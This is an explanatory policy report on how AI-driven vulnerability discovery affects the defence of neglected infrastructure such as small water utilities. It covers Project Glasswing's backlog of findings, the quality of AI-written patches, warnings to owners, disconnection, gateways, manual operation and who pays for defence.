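In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined how AI would affect nine established arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Attackers, for instance, can choose their targets and timing and need only one success, while defenders can arrange their own networks and put several barriers in an attacker's way. AI could strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others. Lohn found no single answer and did not try to combine the assessments, which the paper describes as preliminary.

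The review contains the most hopeful argument for small organisations, which is that they and critical infrastructure would gain the most if AI gave everybody the same expertise. Large companies already employ experts to configure and watch their systems, so extra expertise helps them only a little. Lohn even suggests that small organisations could become harder targets than large ones because they have fewer systems to protect. In principle, a small utility could use several of the advantages in the review, but doing so is harder in practice.

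| Defenders' advantage | How AI could strengthen it | Likely difficulty for a utility with an old controller |
|---|---|---|
| They decide how to arrange the network | gives expert advice on safe settings | somebody has to make the changes, and the controller may offer few settings |
| They can watch their own network | reads and investigates alerts at any hour | the equipment may keep no useful record of activity |
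| They can prepare for failure | identifies serious risks in advance | staff may forget how to run an automated plant by hand |
| They outnumber attackers and share information | passes discoveries on quickly | few others may own the same equipment |

These difficulties don't refute Lohn's argument. Advice on disconnecting an exposed controller would be useful even if nobody could patch the device, and the utility might need to follow that advice only once. AI can also ease the shortage of expertise. But Lohn's prediction is about systems that somebody is willing and able to reconfigure, which fall between maintained and neglected infrastructure. It applies well to a utility that lacks knowledge but poorly to one that lacks replacement equipment.

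Lohn also notes that as attacks become more frequent, defences must improve to keep the number of intrusions steady. An organisation that faces 10 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, can expect one intrusion every two years. If cheap agents raise the number of attempts to 1,000, it has to reduce the chance of success to 0.05% to get the same result. Lohn adds that extra attempts also give defenders more chances to discover an attacker and disrupt the attacker's equipment. This does little to help an organisation that doesn't monitor its systems, although it may benefit from someone else's monitoring.

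### Defenders who don't respond

Murphy and Stone think the theory of an offence-defence balance doesn't describe what happens at most companies. It describes what might happen to a well-funded technology firm if attackers and defenders both improve, because such a firm notices new risks and can invest quickly in response. Trailing-edge organisations often do neither. Much of the projected $213 billion in security spending for 2025 comes from firms that already take security seriously. Other companies tend to increase their spending sharply only after an attack.

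Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Defenders find and repair five of them, while AI raises the share that attackers find from 10% to 90%. The number of flaws attackers can use then rises from about 9.5 to about 85.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can represent this case, since it has separate terms for the two sides' efforts. But the prediction that the balance eventually turns towards defence fails here, because it depends on defenders increasing their efforts too. Murphy and Stone's objection is therefore to how people apply the theory, and it concerns neglected systems almost by definition.

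Their objection concerns willingness to invest as well as ability, and the two call for different remedies. A company that has ignored security can start paying for it after a year of damaging attacks, but a town can't buy a patch for a controller whose manufacturer has closed, even if its council is willing to pay. AI might eventually allow someone else to write the patch, but the town would still have to test it on equipment that is running its water supply.

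One organisation can be on both sides of this divide. If the town's office uses Firefox and accepts updates, it receives Mozilla's 271 fixes without anyone there knowing what they were. Murphy and Stone recognise that smaller organisations benefit in this way from large technology companies' security spending. The controller at the pumping station receives no such updates, and attackers can search its software for flaws with each new model.

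## When defenders find weaknesses automatically, do repairs follow?

So far, repairs have lagged well behind discovery. To fix a flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a patch, tell the owner of each affected system and install the patch. AI has made discovery much faster and can draft many patches, but people still do most of the confirming. There is little sign that AI has sped up warning owners or installing patches, the stages where repairs to neglected systems usually stall.

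### Project Glasswing

The largest public test is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers did. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. Anthropic itself searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners can patch their own products without announcing what they found.

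The May figures below come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), an early progress report, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the project's public dashboard. The November figures come from the last update to the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
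| Candidates that experts checked | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Candidates that experts confirmed | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it, so some of the 23,019 findings may not be real flaws. Outside security firms have to reproduce each candidate, judge how serious it is and write a report, and by November they had checked only 17%. The backlog is growing. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, there were nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

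Maintainers received 5,087 findings, of which Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without an independent check. The other 1,862 went through the security firms, which had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many others.

Maintainers had patched 6% of reported findings as of May and 12% as of November. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before the details become public. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the repairs. Others were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 findings reported by May, they would cover only 39% of them after more than five months.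 Missed patches and withdrawn reports might raise that share, but some of the 629 patches were surely for later reports, which would lower it.

Companies that search their own code seem to do better. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than 20 times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by the same date. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies being able to change the code themselves, without going through a disclosure process and a volunteer. Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws in Firefox fits this explanation.

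### Counting the repairs

VulnCheck reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic's 23,019 findings had produced only 126 published CVEs, or about one for every 180. Much of that gap comes from comparing initial findings with published CVEs, which many repairs never receive. Anthropic's public ledger, which had 1,611 entries at the time, lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic withholds the project's name and any CVE number until the disclosure period ends. Maintainers also decide whether to publish an advisory. VulnCheck's stronger complaint was that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines.

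VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 442 CVEs and only 217 fixes. KIberblick found that both the 217 and the dashboard's figure of 629 fixes come from Anthropic. The 217 counts ledger entries with the status "fixed". The 629 counts all reported findings for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not the maintainers replied. VulnCheck separately compiled its count of 442 CVEs from public records that credit Anthropic, and a CVE number doesn't prove that anyone has repaired the flaw. The 629 is the better estimate of repairs, but it is still small.

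VulnCheck also noted that duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is mainly evidence of poor sorting. VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that other people, and therefore attackers, can find the same flaws during the wait.

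### Overloaded maintainers

Checking a report takes a maintainer's time even if the report is wrong. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview. Hours of checking showed that only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. By November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck gives the results for 34 of them, nine of which still awaited a decision. Of the 25 that curl had decided on, 19 (about three quarters) were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

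OpenSSL, which makes a widely used encryption library, has had a better experience. Its engineer Anton Arapov called the AI reports from 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as human reports and sometimes better (Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's new scanner. They judged that 85 met the company's criteria, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was invalid.

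These results conflict less than they seem to, because a tester can confirm that a program crashes while its maintainer may know that nobody could cause the crash from outside. Testers and maintainers can also disagree about severity. Garrity compared ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%.

OSS Scanner sends findings straight to projects that ask for them, which avoids the queue for outside review but leaves maintainers to confirm the findings themselves. By October Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted them. Its November total is lower, partly because many reports described the same bugs, and maintainers had presumably read some of the duplicates by then. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and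 says the service is meant for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It also favours established projects that matter to infrastructure. A program with 300 users and one part-time author would probably meet neither criterion.

Valid reports also take work to handle. Górny (2026), a maintainer, explains in *The next circle of security hell* that somebody has to decide how important each flaw is and whether a proposed fix creates a new fault. Both judgements can depend on how other people use the software, which its author may not know. By then the flaw may already have a CVE number and an alarming severity score, so users complain until the maintainer changes something.

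Bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, have also come under strain. Atkinson, in *Security Stagflation*, reports that curl ended its paid bounty after low-quality and AI-assisted reports overwhelmed the people sorting them. The bounty company HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty as flaws were found faster than they were fixed. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick. This saves the work of handling them confidentially, but also lets attackers read them.

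NIST, which adds details such as severity to CVE entries, has a similar problem. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws that are on CISA's KEV list, in software that the federal government uses, or in other critical software. A flaw in a rare pump controller may therefore have a CVE number but little of the information that would help an owner judge it.

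Atkinson also reports an objection from FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST found that only about 7% of flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to be exploited or had a high predicted chance of exploitation, and that the number needing urgent repair had stayed nearly flat. An organisation that picks the right flaws to repair first may therefore not need many more staff. But picking them takes skill, and records of past attacks are a poor guide to which flaws matter in obscure equipment.

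### Patches that AI writes

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code from real programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Tasks also included proving that a flaw existed and judging someone else's report, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so this isn't the average cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in all on computing and AI models, and they patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones that they came across, an average of about $6,600 per patched flaw. That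 figure includes searching, failed attempts and several teams working on the same flaw, so a single well-run system might cost much less per patch. It doesn't include people's time.

Many patches that seem to work are wrong. In *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, experts reviewed patches from two general-purpose AI systems that had passed every automatic check. They rejected 20 of 53 from one system (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%). Some patches stopped a crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that its tests missed. Two of the more accurate finalists still got 16% and 21% wrong. All of these systems used 2025 models, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

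Generating the patches cost $120 for one system and $222 for the other, and checking each set took a person-week. At $60 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $2,400, about 11 to 20 times the cost of generating the patches. A more accurate model would produce fewer bad patches, but somebody would still have to check for them until the error rate was low enough to trust the patches unchecked.

All seven teams in the contest released their systems' code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on cloud infrastructure that had existed only for the contest. The researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

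Even a correct patch may not reach users. A project normally repairs its newest code first and then has to copy the repair into the versions people are running. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi discusses research into repairs that were never copied. These gaps used to be very hard to find, but are now easy to find. Maintainers could use this to complete their repairs, but attackers can also learn from the published fix about a flaw that older versions still have.

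### Do owners act on warnings?

Once a patch exists, somebody may have to warn the owners who haven't installed it. Researchers were testing whether such warnings work long before AI agents existed. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Li and colleagues studied servers that still had Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, weeks after its disclosure. They emailed one randomly chosen group of operators first and delayed emailing the other. Patching reached 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the second. The emails helped, but most of the operators who received one had still not patched.

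That flaw was famous and had a patch ready. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested warnings about less famous problems, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach from the internet. They compared messages sent to each network's registered contact with messages sent through national response teams, and short messages with detailed ones. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's contact worked best, but most recipients took no action, many repairs were only partial, and reminders didn't help.

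Reports of weaknesses often reach nobody. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, of which only 2,064 (5.8%) reached anyone. Owners who read the report made a repair about 40% of the time. That is roughly one repair for every 43 reports sent, and some of those owners might have repaired the site anyway. Better wording can do little about the 94% of reports that nobody received.

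The reputation of a warning's sender may matter less than one would expect. Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, sent warnings about infected websites from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. The warnings increased clean-up, but there was no evidence that better-known senders got better results. The study covered websites, so it doesn't show whether a water utility would trust a warning about its pumps from an unknown sender.

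Cutting off the internet connection is much harder to ignore. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, who could then reach little except instructions for removing the infection. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers' infections were gone. But between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who received no warning, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. Email alone had no observable effect. The gain from quarantine was therefore much smaller than 92%, and the infection was one that a household could remove in minutes.

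Public services avoid some of these difficulties by getting owners to sign up first. CISA scans the internet-facing systems of enrolled US organisations for free, and says that they typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. That figure has no comparison group, and organisations that ask for a scan are probably more willing to make repairs than those that don't. CISA also warns organisations that haven't enrolled. In 2023 its ransomware warning programme sent 1,754 notices about vulnerable devices, and owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 of them (49%). Some would have done so without a notice, so the 49% isn't directly comparable with the experiments' results.

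The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group, scans the whole internet every day and sends free reports to national response teams and to network owners who subscribe. Britain's Early Warning service alerts organisations that have registered their internet addresses and domain names. Both can warn those who have signed up, but the number of warnings sent doesn't show how many repairs followed. A utility can't register a modem it has forgotten, and a registered address may be reassigned to another customer within months.

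### Controllers whose owners nobody can identify

Warning the owner is particularly difficult for industrial equipment, because some 94,000 exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, usually registered to a telephone company instead of the owner. Censys calls this the exposure notification gap. The telephone company doesn't operate the controller and can't change its settings, so a researcher's warning may not reach anyone who can.

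The telephone company does, however, have a customer account for the connection. It could forward the warning, although the account may belong to an installer that set up the modem years earlier. In the US, CISA has also been able since 2021 to require internet providers to identify customers whose critical infrastructure has a vulnerability. Independent researchers have no such power, and each demand takes officials' time. An official who could trace 20 hosts a day would need 4,700 working days to trace all 94,000, or nearly 19 years at 250 days a year. A team could do it much faster, but addresses would change while it worked.

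AI could take over part of that search. An agent could compare what a device reveals about itself with public records and suggest a likely owner for a person to check. There seems to be no published trial of this for industrial equipment. If an agent named an owner for 10,000 controllers and was right 90% of the time, it would send 1,000 warnings to the wrong organisations, each describing somebody else's weakness. A first message that asked only whether the equipment was theirs would reduce that danger, but it would also give busy operators another email to ignore. The same ability would help attackers choose targets, so a public list of likely owners would be a bad idea.

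### Where repairs get stuck

The stage that holds up a repair depends mostly on why the system is neglected.

| Cause of neglect | Stage that usually limits repair | Where AI could help most |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the system is reachable | notice to the owner | suggesting likely owners |
| Nobody maintains the product | a patch from the maker | drafting a patch, if someone can test and release it |
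| The equipment can't stop | installation | planning the work and testing in advance |
| Money and staff are short | confirmation or installation | sorting reports and giving clear instructions |

Finding more weaknesses does little for any of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes $35 million in credits for open-source security, which may pay for more scanning, or for AI help with confirming weaknesses and writing patches.

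Automatic installation already works well for browsers and phones, because the maker tests each update on many machines and can send out a fix. Errors are harder to tolerate in a control system. If an agent updated 1,000 controllers and 1% of the updates failed, ten towns might lose automatic control of their pumps on the same night. An attack might do as much damage or more, but it might never come, so a cautious operator will find the update hard to accept.

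An agent could make the job safer by saving the old settings, testing the patch on an identical spare and stopping if anything looked wrong. If there is no spare, the first full test is on the town's water supply, so somebody who can run the plant by hand should be there. The agent also needs the owner's permission, because installing even a perfect patch without it means breaking into the system. The owner might then not learn of the repair until a pump behaves differently.

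## What protects equipment that cannot be repaired?

Some equipment will not be repaired, however many of its flaws are found and reported. The owner can still control who can reach it, or make sure that losing it does little harm.

Some equipment has no maker left to issue patches, and some can't be shut down long enough to install them. Even a public warning about a supported product may not help much. Umbelino reports that 26% of public advisories came with neither a patch nor advice on reducing the risk.

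Other equipment works as its designers intended, but uses a protocol that doesn't check who is sending a command. Patching programming errors doesn't fix this weakness. MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of these protocols have been available for over two decades.

CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, energy, chemicals and food to find out why so few use secure protocols. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component could cost as much as the original, sometimes with a licence fee on top. Operators also worried about delay, since certain protective messages in electrical systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds and checking the sender takes time. Secure protocols rely on digital certificates, which expire, and operators feared that an expired one might block a critical safety message. These worries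 are reasonable for people who must keep a plant running every day and may never face an attack.

### Why owners connected it

Much of the exposed equipment is in unstaffed pump houses, wells and substations, where Censys says a mobile connection may be the best or only option. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports that 59% of one major maker's exposed controllers worldwide are on the networks of three US mobile carriers.

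The connection saves a lot of driving. An operator who would otherwise make a 90-minute round trip to a well three times a week saves 234 hours a year, or nearly six working weeks. A contractor that looks after controls in several towns can also correct a fault without sending anyone.

The utility may not have made the decision itself. WaterISAC, the US water industry's information-sharing group, warns in *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) that outside installers and suppliers set up much of this exposure. An installer that adds a modem saves its staff a trip, but the town bears most of the risk.

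### Taking it off the open internet

During the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, CISA (2026) urged owners to remove controllers from the public internet as soon as possible. Unplugging a modem costs almost nothing, but the utility must then pay staff to drive to the site again, and it must also find every connection. WaterISAC tells utilities to check the modem as well as the controller, since an attacker can use an unprotected modem to bypass the controller's protections.

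Disconnection protects equipment however cheap probing becomes, which obscurity does not. Suppose a controller is worth $200 to an attacker who gets in, and half of all attempts succeed, so the expected gain is $100 per attempt. If an attempt costs $1,000, the attacker loses $900 on average and has no reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the attacker makes an average of $90 from the same controller. But if the controller can't be reached from the internet, every attempt from there fails, and the attacker gains nothing even when attempts are free.

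Disconnecting equipment from the network also stops vandals, hostile states and straying AI agents, none of which need to make a profit, because they can no longer send it commands remotely.

### Gateways and separate networks

In its August guidance, which Paganini (2026) describes in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, CISA tells owners to remove remote access they don't need and secure the rest. The usual way to secure it is a gateway, a computer that checks who is connecting before it passes anything on. The operator signs in to the gateway, and the old controller behind it can stay as it is.

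FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also recommends private mobile networks, which keep a modem's traffic apart from the public internet. Either option requires paying for equipment or a subscription, and somebody has to manage the accounts and install updates. A gateway protects only the part of the network behind it, and an intruder who is already inside that part can still send commands to a controller that doesn't check who sent them.

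Attackers can also target the gateway itself, as they do other popular internet-facing products. Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* includes a February 2026 warning from CISA and its partners that attackers around the world were using a previously undisclosed flaw to break into Cisco systems that manage connections between sites. The FBI and EPA recommend mobile versions of the same general technology. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2026) listed several gateway and remote-access products among those whose flaws concerned it most in the first quarter of the year.

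A gateway is still usually an improvement, because its maker issues patches for its weaknesses and the maker of the old controller doesn't. But if the utility installs the gateway and then forgets about it, in ten years it will have two neglected devices.

Separating the plant's network from the office network is meant to protect the pumps when somebody in the office eventually opens a malicious email. Operators told CISA that the cost of separation was more predictable and easier to justify than the cost of secure protocols. Most of the work is finding every link between the two networks and deciding which ones the business needs, such as the one that sends daily flow figures to the billing staff.

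Exceptions and shared passwords weaken the barrier. In a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector, intruders used default passwords to move on to operators' screens and remote control units, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. Changing those passwords would have cost far less than rebuilding the network.

### Replacing it

Of these options, only replacement removes the old weaknesses for good. It is also the most expensive, and attackers can reach the new controller just as easily if an installer plugs it into the same open modem. Newer models often have more functions that an attacker can try to exploit.

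Buyers can at least demand better defaults. Purchasing guidance from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends products with no default passwords, with older insecure protocols switched off, and with security features included in every version. It also addresses the operators' fear about certificates by recommending products that raise an obvious alarm when a certificate expires but let critical processes continue.

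The FBI and EPA advise utilities to keep a rolling 12-month forecast of equipment about to lose support and review it every quarter. If a replacement is late, the utility should isolate the old device and set a firm date for retiring it. A forecast costs little and gives a small town time to find money for replacements. But industrial hardware can stay in service for decades, so a controller bought this year may well outlast its maker's support too.

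### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation limits what attackers can achieve, however they get in, but it doesn't keep them out. The FBI and EPA found that the harm to the utilities attacked in July depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual control and partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it. Some places lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

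The cost of manual operation is mostly labour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a plant continuously takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A utility with two operators couldn't do that for long. Many small systems need less attention because a full tank gives the staff several hours between visits. Even so, CISA reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

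Staff also have to know when something is wrong. Paganini reports that in some of the July cases the attackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so an operator who trusted the screen might not have switched over in time. Gauges that work without the controller help, as does regular practice.

Returning to automatic control requires a clean copy of the controller's program. At least one organisation found changes to the programs at several of its sites, and the FBI and EPA advise checking a backup before restoring it. For controllers that have a key switch, they also recommend leaving it in the position that blocks changes to the program. Someone then has to visit the site to make a legitimate change.

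### Has exposure fallen?

Total industrial exposure has barely changed since 2024, but some groups of equipment have become less reachable. The first four rows below come from Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026), which tracks device types that Iranian attackers had targeted or shown interest in. The fifth combines the July figures in *CISA Alert* with an April count from Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026). The last comes from Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (2025).

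| Equipment | First count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers often used in water systems | 1,697 (June 2025) | 1,649 (March 2026) | −2.8% |
| Fuel-station software | 123 (June 2025) | 85 (March 2026) | −30.9% |
| Industrial screens, meters and controllers | 2,639 (June 2025) | 2,303 (March 2026) | −12.7% |
| Building-control systems | 43,167 (June 2025) | 40,200 (March 2026) | −6.9% |
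| One maker's controllers in the US | 3,891 (April 2026) | 2,945 (July 2026) | −24.3% |
| Open control screens at US water facilities | over 300 (October 2024) | under 20 (May 2025) | over −90% |

The first four falls are weaker evidence than they look. The largest in percentage terms was a fall of only 38 installations. The count of building-control systems rose to over 62,000 in September 2025 before dropping back, and Censys doesn't know why, so a net fall of about 3,000 could easily be noise. Censys knew of no Iranian attack on those systems and included them because Iran-linked hackers had asked an AI chatbot about them.

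The number of water controllers fell slightly overall, but changes in individual countries were larger. The count fell by 39% in the US and 26% in the Netherlands, but rose by 12% in Israel. The Israeli count had fallen from May 2025 to a low in August and September, when concern about Iranian attacks was high, and then climbed steadily to nearly 200. Censys makes no claim about the cause. If owners did disconnect their controllers out of alarm, some seem to have reconnected them later for convenience.

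Public warnings may explain part of the fall in the fifth row. Rockwell Automation (2026), which makes those controllers, told customers on 20 March to take them off the internet, and US agencies issued their own warning on 7 April, the day of the first count. By 30 July the number online had fallen by 24% in the US and about 9% elsewhere, as one would expect if American owners had heeded the warnings more than others.

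Cheek cautions that two snapshots aren't enough to distinguish repairs from mobile links that come and go. Cheek found that the total changed by only about 1% from one day to the next, so random dropouts seem unlikely to explain a fall of a quarter, though a change in one large carrier's network might. The July count also came three days after the attacks began, by which time the attackers had cut off some controllers and worried owners may have unplugged others.

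A lot of equipment is still online despite warnings. Makers have been telling customers since at least 2018 not to connect controllers directly to the internet. In August 2026 the security firm Forescout still found 2,844 Rockwell controllers online in the US, according to CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*.

The water control screens are the best evidence that exposure can fall quickly. Censys found almost 400 of them, including 264 that anyone could view and 40 that anyone could operate. It expected utilities to ignore a message from a stranger, so it contacted the software's manufacturer and the EPA instead. Nine days later, 24% of the open systems had protection, and by mid-November 58% did. Censys tracked systems whose addresses changed, so it didn't count them as protected just because they had moved.

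There was no comparison group, but few owners would have disconnected so quickly by coincidence. The public warning, EPA and CISA's *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024), can't explain the early progress either, because it is dated 13 December. The circumstances were unusually good because one manufacturer had supplied all the software and helped its customers, and the systems gave enough information to locate most of the plants. Officials can't locate a controller this way when they know only an internet address belonging to a telephone company.

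### What explains Europe's decline?

Official warnings are the most plausible explanation for falling exposure, although only in Belgium. Umbelino reports that exposure there fell by 42% for one widely used industrial protocol and by 50% for another used in buildings between the first and second halves of 2025. Organisations that register under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, can receive an alert when the authorities notice a vulnerable system at one of their addresses (News.belgium, 2025). *Cyber Threat Landscape and Actions Taken in Belgium* (2026) reports that the country's cyber agency sent 32,005 direct warnings with advice on repairs in 2025.

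It is unknown how many of those warnings concerned industrial equipment. The law can't be the whole explanation, because it applies across the EU, yet exposure for the first of those protocols rose over the same period by 86% in Portugal and 56% in the Netherlands. How actively each country contacts owners may matter more than the law, but nobody seems to have tested this. There is also no comparable account of the declines in France and Italy.

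### Ways in through offices and suppliers

An attacker who can't reach a controller from the internet can still try the office network. Suppose 30% of attempts get into the office network and 10% of those go on to reach the controller. Then 3% of all attempts reach it, and if the controller is worth $200 to the attacker, the expected gain is $6 per attempt. Separation has lowered the break-even cost from $100 to $6, but attempts that cost less than $6 are still profitable, so this protection depends on the price of an attack.

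The price is now much higher than that. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, and nobody was defending the network. A state that wants disruption might readily pay that much. Another attacker might break into the office anyway to hold its files to ransom, then look for a way to the plant at little extra cost. Agents are well suited to this work because they can examine old accounts and forgotten links for hours.

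If a contractor can reach twenty such controllers, breaking into its network could be worth $4,000 to an attacker instead of $200. The FBI and EPA noticed similar network set-ups, provided by third parties, at several victims of the July attacks, and warned that this similarity may let attackers repeat a successful attack. A gateway that the contractor runs for all its customers could have the same drawback. A utility can reduce the risk by switching on the contractor's access only while a job is under way, but somebody then has to be there to switch it on.

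The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns in its *Cyber threat bulletin* that AI lets even unskilled attackers attempt more complex and disruptive attacks on operational technology, but it expects standard precautions to deal with most of the threat it describes. That is plausible for attacks that rely on an open connection, but less certain for a patient intruder in a connected office, who can make unlimited attempts to get through a barrier that nobody watches. Umbelino reports that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks have any monitoring, and that 30% of incident investigations in 2025 began because a human operator felt something was wrong. Operators who regularly run the plant by hand are more likely to notice such problems.

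## Who pays to defend neglected infrastructure?

The owner usually pays for defence, but much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. If a small water utility's pumps stop, restaurants close, the clinic sends patients elsewhere, and a neighbouring town on the same main may lose pressure. Economists call this harm to others an externality. An owner that ignores it will spend too little on defence, even if it judges its own risk correctly.

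Suppose a successful attack would cost a utility $20,000 in overtime and repairs, and its customers and neighbours another $180,000. A gateway costs $3,000 a year and prevents 80% of successful attacks. A monitoring service costs another $2,000 a year and prevents 75% of the rest. These figures are invented. The table shows the average yearly saving from each measure.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Who saves | If the risk of attack is 2% a year | If it is 10% a year |
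|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | $3,000 | the utility | $320 | $1,600 |
| Gateway | $3,000 | everyone, including the utility | $3,200 | $16,000 |
| Monitoring as well | $2,000 | the utility | $60 | $300 |
| Monitoring as well | $2,000 | everyone, including the utility | $600 | $3,000 |

At the lower risk, only the gateway's total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost. If cheaper attacks raise the risk to 10%, monitoring becomes worthwhile too, so the amount worth spending rises from $3,000 to $5,000 a year. The utility itself would still lose money on each measure. It would want the gateway if the risk passed about 19%, but it would still have to find the $3,000.

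The example treats the utility as a business that considers only its own finances. Many small utilities belong to the towns they serve, so customers can vote for better protection. But voters notice a higher water bill and can't easily tell whether a controller is secure. Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* attributes the chronic underfunding of water utilities to their dependence on local political will to raise rates.

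When a town secures its water pumps, some of the benefit also goes to people who don't vote there. If a hostile state wants to disrupt several hundred towns at once, each town that secures its pumps makes the whole country slightly safer but gets little of that benefit itself. Corman (2026) told Congress that water utilities find spending on resilience hard to justify, particularly for national security. Corman also thinks private companies are unlikely to develop solutions for these utilities because the utilities lack money.

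### The water rule that the EPA withdrew

A government can require owners to spend more. In March 2023 the EPA told US states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys, their regular audits of public water systems. *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023), from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators, explains that the EPA presented this as an interpretation of existing regulations. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the policy in court, and two water industry associations joined them. The court suspended it in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the judges had decided whether it was lawful.

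The states argued that the EPA had created a new rule without the required public notice (NACWA, *EPA withdraws drinking water cybersecurity memo*, 2023). They also said Congress had limited cybersecurity requirements to large systems (Regulatory Oversight, *EPA withdraws cybersecurity rule for public water systems*, 2023). The industry associations thought sanitary surveys were the wrong tool and would burden both states and utilities.

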